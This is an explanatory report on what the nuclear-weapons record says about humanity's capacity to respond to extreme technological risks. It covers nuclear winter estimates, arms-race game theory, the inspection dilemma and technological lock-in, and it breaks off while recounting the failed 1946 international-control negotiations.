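# Does the nuclear-weapons record show that humanity cannot respond to extreme technological risks?

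## The claim and two readings of the nuclear record

The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used one in war since, although nine states now hold about 12,000 of them. People who study threats to humanity as a whole often return to this history because it is the longest run of evidence on whether states can act together against a danger they created. Some conclude from it that humanity is unfit to handle such technology, while others find the same eight decades fairly reassuring.

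### The weapons and the states that hold them

The first bombs worked by fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. In a large enough mass of material, this chain reaction grows out of control in a tiny fraction of a second. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, use a fission explosion to heat and compress forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy. Explosive yield is usually measured in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. *Producing Collapse* (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022) puts the yields of the hydrogen bombs introduced in the 1950s at about a thousand times those of the 1945 bombs. In 1955 a secret British committee judged that about ten hydrogen bombs of 10,000 kilotons each, falling on or near the western half of the United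 Kingdom, would make normal activity there "completely impossible".

A nuclear explosion does damage through heat, blast and radiation. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how the heat can burn people and ignite materials kilometres away, while the shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. An explosion near the ground also throws up radioactive debris, some of which falls nearby within a day.

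An intercontinental missile can cross 10,000 kilometres in about 25 minutes at the average speed Mian and Pelopidas give, while a bomber needs more than ten hours. They regard protection against such missiles as effectively impossible. Nuclear-armed states rely instead on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than it could gain. The think tank Defense Priorities describes the result as a paradox, in which nuclear war always remains possible but the terror of it makes it highly unlikely. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to carry it out. One way to ensure this is to keep weapons on high alert, ready to launch within minutes, so that a government can fire them before incoming warheads arrive. A leader may then have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. SIPRI, the Stockholm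 peace research institute, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026. Nearly all were Russian or American, and a smaller number were British or French.

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Most states renounce nuclear weapons under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises the first five nuclear-armed states listed here as possessors and obliges them to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

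A large war could also kill people in countries that no warhead hits. If soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the air, it could stay there for years. It would dim the sunlight, cool the ground and cut harvests. Researchers call the severe version of this nuclear winter, and they disagree about how severe it would be. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) compares two groups of modellers. One estimates more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from a war between Russia and the United States. The other expects the fires to produce and spread less soot, with milder results. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that the studies largely agree that the globe would cool if large amounts of soot got high enough, but disagree about whether that would happen.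 Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while scientists at the US weapons laboratories tend to doubt them.

The National Academies study gives no figure for the outcome. Uncertainty accumulates at every step from explosion to harvest, and the National Academies found it greatest in the fires and in the responses of ecosystems and people. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Researchers are still finding new harms. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) models damage to the ozone layer and finds that a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century, a small number compared with the famine estimates.

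Even the worst of these estimates falls short of extinction. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, objects to carelessly calling nuclear war an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. But the risk is extreme even without counting the effects of smoke. Mian and Pelopidas cite a simulation of a war between the United States and Russia in which blast, immediate heat and radiation alone killed or injured more than 90 million people within a few hours.

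### Two camps

In a 2020 blog post, *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris divides members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, into two camps. The first, towards which Shlegeris leans, sees many near misses and leaders who approved plainly reckless arrangements such as Dead Hand, a Soviet system for retaliating even after an attack had killed the leadership. Many of the stories come from *The Doomsday Machine*, a 2017 book by the former US nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg. The second camp points out that no nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945, which is the best result possible. The disagreement arose from forecasts about AI. By Shlegeris's account, people in the second camp tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10%, and people in the first at something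 like 40 to 80%.

Most of the post is a conversation between Shlegeris and an imagined opponent. The opponent distrusts dramatic stories, prefers to count outcomes, and doubts that coordination failures have ever led to anything very bad. Shlegeris offers climate change, state biological weapons programmes and the response to COVID-19 as counterexamples. The opponent answers that people would do better when the stakes are really high, but Shlegeris sees no sign that states handled nuclear weapons noticeably better than lesser problems.

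Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the opponent's lines were mostly a fair account of Shah's own views. Shah added that if really bad failures have not happened, some filter probably makes them unlikely, even if nobody can yet say what it is. Shah said this belief would be much weaker if COVID-19 were proved to have come from a biosecurity failure. The rest of the exchange is about probability, including which bets would have paid off in 1945 and how far survivors can trust a record that only survivors can read.

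Published work supports both readings. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that the absence of nuclear war owes something to both skill and luck, and that luck eventually runs out. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself dangerous. On the hopeful side, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that only nine states have the bomb because the great majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful.

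These four are not all addressing the same question. Robichaud explains why the bomb spread so little, and concedes that efforts to limit the growth of existing arsenals went less well. Rendall asks what happens if deterrence has to work for centuries. Even when two authors look at the same kind of event, they can judge it differently. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which Pelopidas co-wrote, concludes that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. An officer who prevents a launch by disobeying an order is evidence both for Tertrais's view that the people were prudent and for the Chatham House view that the system was not, so a verdict that humanity handled it well or badly is too coarse for such a case.

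### Five tests of a collective response

This report breaks the phrase "collectively unable to respond" into five tests, because a state, or all states together, can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Signs of failure | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the technology before anyone builds it | States foresee the danger and build the weapon anyway | Rivals agree to hold off and can check on each other |
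| Limiting its spread | Most states that could build it do so | Most capable states refrain, and keep refraining |
| Limiting its quantity | Arsenals grow well beyond any stated need | Possessors cut to a level at which a war would do far less harm |
| Avoiding its use | A weapon explodes in war or by accident | No weapon explodes, for reasons that would hold in the next crisis |
| Learning from warnings | The same kind of failure recurs | Owners change equipment, procedures or policy after an alarm |

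The first test came up more than once and has the clearest result. In 1949, after the fission bomb, a US government committee of leading physicists strongly advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, as Mian and Pelopidas recount, but the United States built it anyway.

Whether the reduction in warheads counts as a success depends heavily on the measure. The world's inventory has fallen by more than 80% from its peak in the 1980s. But in 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that about 400 of the weapons then in the US arsenal would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a society. By that measure, the 12,000 warheads that remain are still far more than it would take to destroy the countries concerned.

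Non-use is the most important test and the hardest to assess, because either good management or good luck could produce it. The way nuclear-armed states responded to alarms can help distinguish the two. A long period of non-use is more likely to reflect skill if they fixed what went wrong after each alarm, but luck becomes the better explanation if the same faults kept returning.

### "Cannot" and "does not"

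The strong claim is that humanity cannot respond adequately to extreme technological risks, whatever anyone tries, because of rivalry between states or the way people think about remote disasters. A single case would refute this claim if states recognised an extreme danger, gave up something they valued to reduce it, and kept to the agreement once it became inconvenient. Failures give the claim strong support only if conditions were favourable. If a government failed because it had no workable remedy, or no time to apply one, its failure shows little about what governments can do when they have both.

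Rendall is pessimistic, but he does not make the strong claim. He writes that disarmament would be feasible under an international government with the power to enforce it, but that states do not rank it above other values such as sovereignty. He likewise complains that the West had an opening at the end of the Cold War and did not give it priority. This may offer little comfort, since states that could act but never chose to would leave much the same record as states that could not. But priorities sometimes change, so Rendall's account leaves open a future response that the strong claim rules out.

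Weaker claims fit the history better, and each calls for its own counter-evidence.

One reading is that humanity responds late. Robichaud's account supports this: strong rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took three decades to develop and required shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. Serious restraint adopted before any shock would be evidence against this reading.

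Another reading is that humanity responds only in part, reducing a danger without eliminating it. Evidence against this would be states eliminating a danger entirely and verifying that it was gone.

The most cynical version of the claim is that humanity responds only when great powers gain. Robichaud describes the United States and the Soviet Union as tacit partners in keeping others from acquiring weapons that both of them kept. It would count against this claim if a great power accepted limits on its own forces and gave up an advantage over its rivals by doing so, or if weaker states won restraint over a great power's objections. "Gain" has to mean an advantage over other states. Any government that signs a treaty presumably sees some benefit in it, so if "gain" also included the safety that everyone shares, no evidence could count against the claim.

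A logically weaker claim here does not necessarily describe a smaller danger. A late response may be good enough if the technology gives survivable warnings first, but it is no better than no response if humanity cannot recover from the first serious failure.

### One history and no control group

Nobody can compare this world with one in which states made no effort, or a better effort, to contain nuclear weapons, the way a medical trial compares treated and untreated patients. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* contrasts nuclear weapons with air travel, where there are so many flights and incidents that investigators can learn from the pattern and reduce accidents. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so there is little data for ordinary frequency statistics.

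Bennett's remedy is to compare crises within the one history we have. A researcher can trace step by step how close leaders came to using a nuclear weapon in one crisis, then compare it with a similar crisis in which nobody seems to have considered using one. Britain's war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 may be an example of the latter. Bennett acknowledges a weakness in this method: any public list of close calls is incomplete and biased, because governments keep them secret and those involved have reasons to play them down or, occasionally, exaggerate them. Bennett treats such a list as giving a lower bound on the danger.

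Old forecasts can roughly substitute for the missing comparison, because they record what informed people expected before anyone knew the result. But a forecast may have been wrong from the start, or it may have alarmed governments into the action that falsified it. Government archives can sometimes distinguish these cases by showing what leaders knew and why they acted. Scouras observes that, as the documents came out, Cold War deterrence turned out to have been less simple and less robust than it seemed at the time. Other dangerous technologies provide further cases, though each differs from the bomb in ways that may matter.

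A volume on the likelihood of nuclear war, edited by Scouras, draws on four methods: case studies, expert judgement, engineering-style risk models and the theory of complex systems. It treats combining them as a separate problem. Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when their errors have different sources. Ten retellings of the same near miss are one piece of evidence, whereas a treaty record, a declassified memo and a count of abandoned weapons programmes could have supported different conclusions.

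## Theory: why states might fail to act together on a dangerous technology

In a collective-action problem, each party acts in its own interest and helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Arms races seem to be an example. Two rivals spend heavily on weapons, neither gets ahead for long, and both end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had started. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find arms races as puzzling as war, because rivals could in principle negotiate the result that arming would give them and save the expense. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of its output. Yet Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

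### The arms race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of an arms race. In both, two states decide at the same time whether to arm or disarm. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The same values apply to the other state with the roles reversed.

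| This state's choice | Rival disarms | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Arm (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| Arm (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 5 if it alone arms, 4 if neither state does, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if neither armed. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would disarm would still arm.

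The assurance game changes only the payoff for arming alone, which falls to 3, perhaps because weapons are expensive and the government has no wish to dominate anyone. Each state now does best by matching the other, but fear can still keep both armed. If a government puts the chance that its rival will disarm at p, disarming is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Disarming is therefore better only if p exceeds two-thirds. If two governments each think the other is 60% likely to disarm, both will arm, even though neither wants an arms race.

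With nuclear weapons the threshold could be much higher, because a government that expects to be destroyed if its rival successfully deceives it would rate being the lone disarmer far below 0. If it rated that outcome at −20, it would disarm only if it were about 96% sure that its rival would disarm too.

Verification means checking, through inspectors, satellites or spies, that a state is keeping its word. Suppose a government playing the assurance game thinks its rival is equally likely to disarm or to arm in secret, and inspectors would catch a secret programme 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival has disarmed rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. That is above two-thirds, so the government does better to disarm.

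Inspections that continue after the agreement also lower the threshold. Assume that a state that catches a cheat in time can rearm, leaving both with 2. If each side would detect cheating 80% of the time, disarming in the assurance game is the better choice once p exceeds about 18%. The same inspections change the prisoner's dilemma even more. A cheat now gets 5 only one time in five and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.6, which is less than the 4 it would get by complying. Cheating a rival who complies is worse than complying whenever the detection rate is above one-third. Coe and Vaynman conclude more generally that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, even when one side has aggressive aims.

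### The inspection dilemma

Arms control is rare, though effective monitoring should make it common. Coe and Vaynman argue that it is rare because inspectors learn more about a state than whether it is complying.

In their basic model, one state might arm in secret, and the other could respond with a military build-up or a war. The two can instead make a deal that rewards the first state for holding back. With the discounting of future payoffs left out, that state will not cheat in secret if

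[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict. G is what the state would gain by becoming newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. A higher τ always makes cheating less attractive. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection had no side effects, some level of it short of perfect detection would be enough to deter cheating, however great the temptation.

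Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. The inspecting state needs enough access to be sure the other is complying, but too much access may tempt it to exploit what it has learned. If the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal, even though both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman reach similar results when both sides can arm.

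The severity of the dilemma depends on what the deal limits. Holding a technically advanced state to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a secret arsenal shifts the balance of power more when the agreed number is zero. Cuts may therefore be feasible where abolition is not. Small arsenals may also depend on concealment to survive an attack. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger) expects it to be harder to combine monitoring with security in South Asia or the Middle East for this kind of reason. Civilian uses are another obstacle. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and states do not want to give up the civilian ones.

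Between the world wars, the same great powers limited some weapons and not others. They agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily follow the work. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on British help against Germany if it found out.

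Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more extreme case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing United Nations inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to bring down the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to keep the inspectors out, and both countries would have avoided the 2003 war.

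American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but similar talks, known as SALT I, later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by the time of SALT I could count missiles in fixed silos without anyone's permission. But satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated. In the first round of talks on that treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide its waste and incompetence.

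Coe and Vaynman note that these three sets of rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The inspection dilemma may not have caused all of that spending, since the talks could also have failed for other reasons. There is also less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. Still, SALT I and the INF Treaty are evidence against the view that rivals are incapable of restraint, because both were agreed while the rivalry continued, after a technical obstacle to agreement had become smaller.

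Politics also changed between the two INF rounds. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state can open the way to an agreement by making the rival's intentions harder to read. A government that is sure its rival would cheat won't sign an agreement, but it may risk one with strict inspections once it begins to doubt that. The assurance game shows how political change and inspections could work together. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will disarm, it will arm even with inspectors who catch 80% of cheating. If it thinks the chance is 50% but has no inspectors, it will still arm. If it thinks the chance is 50% and has the inspectors, it does better to disarm.

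### Too early to agree, too late to change

In these games, states know the danger. When a technology is new, states may not agree that it is dangerous, and by the time they do, they may depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem, now often called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

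*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall 2026, European Journal of International Relations) applies this idea to the bomb, building on work by the late political scientist Nathan Sears. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all of humanity that calls for extraordinary measures. Sears's dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, finds that whether macrosecuritisation succeeds depends chiefly on whether the great powers agree or compete. A theory in which states always fail could not account for the mixed record Sears was trying to explain. As a colleague recalls in *Nathan Sears*, the great powers had accepted the need for extraordinary action on some threats, including nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, but not on others.

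Rendall argues that there was no agreement in 1945 that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's survival or required extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even for world government, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. An American plan for international control failed in the years after 1946. By the time most people recognised the danger, the technology was locked in, meaning that institutions, interests and strategies had formed around it and made it hard to give up. Walker (2020) lists other names for this resistance to change, including entrapment, entrenchment and embeddedness. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations for such failures unconvincing. They look instead to how people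 think about time, since calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's future might end.

Rabitz (2025) makes the most general version of the argument in *A theory of international technology regulation*, giving two reasons why states struggle to agree on a new technology. First, governments are uncertain about its risks, technical possibilities and commercial value, so they form different views of what they stand to gain or lose. Second, only a few states have the technology at first. They enjoy most of the benefits and can often pass the risks on to others, so they want light rules, while everyone else wants strict ones. Both obstacles shrink as knowledge accumulates and the technology spreads, but lock-in grows over the same period. Rabitz therefore expects early rules to be weak and later rules to turn them into law without changing much of their substance.

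Rabitz tests this on synthetic biology, which is still at the early stage, and on civilian nuclear power, which is well past it. Before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, many international reactor safety standards were voluntary. Within a year, states had adopted two new conventions, but these covered notification and assistance after an accident rather than prevention. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety then made existing technical standards binding, but its provisions for reporting and review were weak. This pattern fits the theory, but it is harder to show that lock-in was the cause, because states would have to have agreed on stronger rules without it. They might have rejected international oversight of their power stations anyway to protect their sovereignty.

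In Rabitz's theory, regulation is more likely to succeed when all the states that matter expect a technology to do them more harm than good. It is also more likely to succeed when negotiators can link it to another issue, so that each side gives up what it values less in return for what it values more. The NPT, for example, promised states access to civilian nuclear technology if they renounced the bomb. Free-riding is also less of a problem when states can exclude outsiders from the benefits of cooperation.

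Rabitz notes that states with nuclear weapons tend to oppose disarmament, while states without them tend to favour it. Rabitz also expects agreement to become easier as a technology spreads, but this seems doubtful for nuclear weapons, because each additional nuclear-armed state is another party that must agree to disarm, accept inspectors and trust the others.

### Benefits now, costs later

Lock-in would matter less if the people who decided to keep nuclear weapons also suffered the resulting harm. Rendall argues in a 2022 article that much of the harm falls on others. He describes deterrence as a "front-loaded" good, a term from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Nuclear-armed states immediately gain status and, in the common view, a lower risk of conventional war. The harm comes only when deterrence fails, possibly long after the people who relied on it have died.

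Leaders might accept this partly because a small annual risk remains small over their time in office, even if it becomes large over centuries. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is p every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding war for n years is then (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk is about 4% over a US president's eight years in office and about 63% over 200 years.

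A president who halved the annual risk to 0.25% would lower the chance of war during those eight years by two percentage points. If later presidents kept the risk at that level, the chance over 200 years would fall by 24 points, from 63% to 39%. Most of the people who benefited would be born too late to vote for that president, and nobody could prove that the policy had prevented a war. If the president did nothing and no war occurred, the next president would face the same 4% risk over eight years and the same temptation to leave the problem to a successor.

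Quiet periods also make people careless. Rendall compares nuclear deterrence with the space shuttle programme, in which NASA officials worried less about small design flaws as successful flights accumulated, until the Challenger disaster. Surveys suggest that the public tends to see nuclear war as a problem for the distant future. Rendall argues that official negotiations can make this complacency worse, because they let governments appear to be acting while putting off the hard decisions.

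Rendall goes further and argues that catastrophe is inevitable if nothing changes. If the annual risk is constant, the probability of war approaches certainty over time, but how long that takes depends heavily on the size of the risk. Rendall thinks the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. At one in a hundred, the chance of war over 200 years is about 87%, while at one in a million it is about 0.02%.

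The argument also depends on the annual risk not falling towards zero too quickly. If the risk always stays above some fixed level, however low, war is certain eventually. But if it starts at 0.5% and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each year, all the future yearly risks add up to only 25%, and the chance that war ever happens is about 22%. With a much slower decline, such as a risk of 0.5% divided by n in year n, the yearly risks add up without limit, so war is still certain eventually, though it could take an extremely long time.

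Rendall accepts that the risk could fall. Unforeseen developments could make nuclear weapons harmless or irrelevant, and the kind of stable peace now found in Western Europe could spread. The next nuclear war might also be small, although Rendall thinks states are no more likely to keep every nuclear war limited than to avoid nuclear war forever. The claim of inevitability therefore holds only if states never reduce the danger enough, so it is not evidence that they are unable to reduce it.

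### Unwilling, not unable

The explanations so far mostly assume that states would be better off without nuclear weapons. But many governments think that fear of nuclear retaliation has prevented another war between great powers, and that disarmament would make such a war more likely. If they are right, the numbers in the games are wrong. Suppose mutual armament is worth 4 because it keeps the peace, and mutual disarmament only 2. States that stay armed would then have chosen the better result, and there would be no collective-action problem to solve.

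This is a serious argument, and its strength depends on how bad a nuclear war would be. According to Rendall, wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times, or roughly 2% a year. Suppose nuclear weapons cut that to 0.5% a year but made every remaining great-power war nuclear. They would save lives on average only if a nuclear war killed fewer than four times as many people as a conventional one. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, so the break-even point for a war of that size is about 280 million. The highest estimates for a war between Russia and the United States, at more than 5 billion deaths, are far above this. If the climate models that predict milder effects are right, the death toll would be much closer to the break-even point. The calculation also assumes that nuclear weapons caused the whole reduction, although the long peace between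 great powers since 1945 could be partly chance.

Some sceptics of arms control put more weight on hostile intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, criticises commentators who assume that hostile states are "willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical". Coe and Vaynman would reply that hostility alone cannot explain the failure, since even a government that wants nuclear superiority should prefer to spend as little as possible on it. That reply works if weapons are only a means of getting one's way in disputes. But if having them keeps the peace, a deal to give them up creates no value for the two sides to share, so S in the formula is zero or less and even perfect inspection would not help.

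Rendall's main answer is that deterrence may be a good bet for the people who now rely on it and still be wrong. *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (Rendall 2007) argues that relying on deterrence is foolish if its defenders are mistaken and exploitative if they are correct, because people alive today get a better chance of dying naturally while those born after a nuclear war would have to live with the damage. The 2022 article adds that defenders often compare harms that would last for very different lengths of time. If the Soviet Union had conquered the United States, communist rule might have lasted a few decades, whereas the effects of a large nuclear war could be permanent.

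This is a strong moral objection, but anyone who makes it concedes much of the point about choice. If every living generation gains from deterrence, the conflict is between generations more than between states, and inspectors cannot resolve it. People not yet born cannot bargain or threaten to arm if others break a promise. Rendall is discouraged by three decades of climate negotiations, in which rich states made only limited sacrifices for other countries or for the future. He expects a solution, if there is one, to come from a technological or political innovation that makes the weapons unnecessary.

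The defence of deterrence also justifies less than states have done. It is a reason to keep some nuclear weapons, but not necessarily thousands. In the 2007 article, Rendall argues that a minimal deterrent should be just as stable, and that even if it is not, most defenders of deterrence should want deep cuts because they expect wars to continue. His later article notes that states have not even taken their missiles off high alert. Some planners would answer that a force must be large or ready to fire to survive a first strike. A government that accepts this can still say it is choosing deterrence, but its choice depends on what its rival does, and both could choose differently if each could check what the other was doing.

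## The archives: the attempt at international control, 1944 to 1949

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up under a system of international control. An international authority would have run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, in place of national governments. The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own plan. The two governments never agreed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This was the one serious attempt to stop a nuclear arms race before it began. Historians can now compare both governments' public statements with some of their private documents.

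### Early warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an arms race more than a year before the first nuclear test. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged each of them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and that Roosevelt seems mainly to have concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

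Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, raised the same problem inside the government. In September 1944 they told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could provoke an arms race with the Soviet Union. They suggested sharing the science, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international body carry out inspections. Stimson at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its rule at home in exchange for atomic information. In September 1945, shortly before he retired, he dropped that demand and proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would refrain from building a bomb, while the West would refrain from using one and share the peaceful applications. He did not explain how anyone would check or enforce this.

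By the end of the year international control was official American policy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support it after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviet Union. He adopted a version of Bush's plan that began with scientific exchange, moved on to inspections and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, where the negotiations would take place.

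### Ownership instead of inspection

Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which asked five consultants to work out a detailed plan. David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, did most of the drafting. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that the most obvious approach, banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, would not work.

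Part of the difficulty was technical. Making reactor fuel involves much the same steps as making bomb material, so an inspector would have to judge what a factory's owners intended as well as what they were doing. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, or they would miss any new method of cheating. But Barnard and colleagues put more weight on the human problems. They cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to keep track of individual scientists, probably including students, and few able people would want such dreary work. Every check would imply that the host government might be lying. And a government that feared its rivals were cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first, just as the same fear keeps both sides armed in the assurance game.

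They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. The authority's monopoly would make inspection much simpler. An inspector who found a uranium mine would not have to trace where the ore went, because any mine not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine an "unambiguous danger signal". The authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that nobody could get ahead of it. Its plants would be spread among several countries, so that a state that seized the ones on its territory would gain no decisive lead and the others would have time to respond.

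The plan relied on two technical assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The first was that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with a large effort, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on denaturing. The second was that rich uranium ore was rare enough to control. By the 1950s, prospectors had found far more of it than expected (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

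### Two plans and a deadlock

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. He presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. His main addition was to call for fixed penalties for violations and to bar the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block those penalties. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history.

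Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise scientific exchange and oversee compliance.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials and plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority runs the plants, with more room for private mining | They stay in national hands |
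| American bombs | The United States gives them up late, on a schedule to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishing violations | Left open | Fixed penalties that no state can veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Gromyko's plan had an obvious weakness. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of the debate on Papers Past, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens pointed out that thirty countries had signed a ban on using gas and germ weapons in 1925, yet the major powers had kept researching them and held large stocks during the war. Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among states could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*.

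On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, follows the talks through two more reports. In the second, in May 1948, the commission acknowledged a stalemate. The delegates suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet test.

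### What they could not agree on

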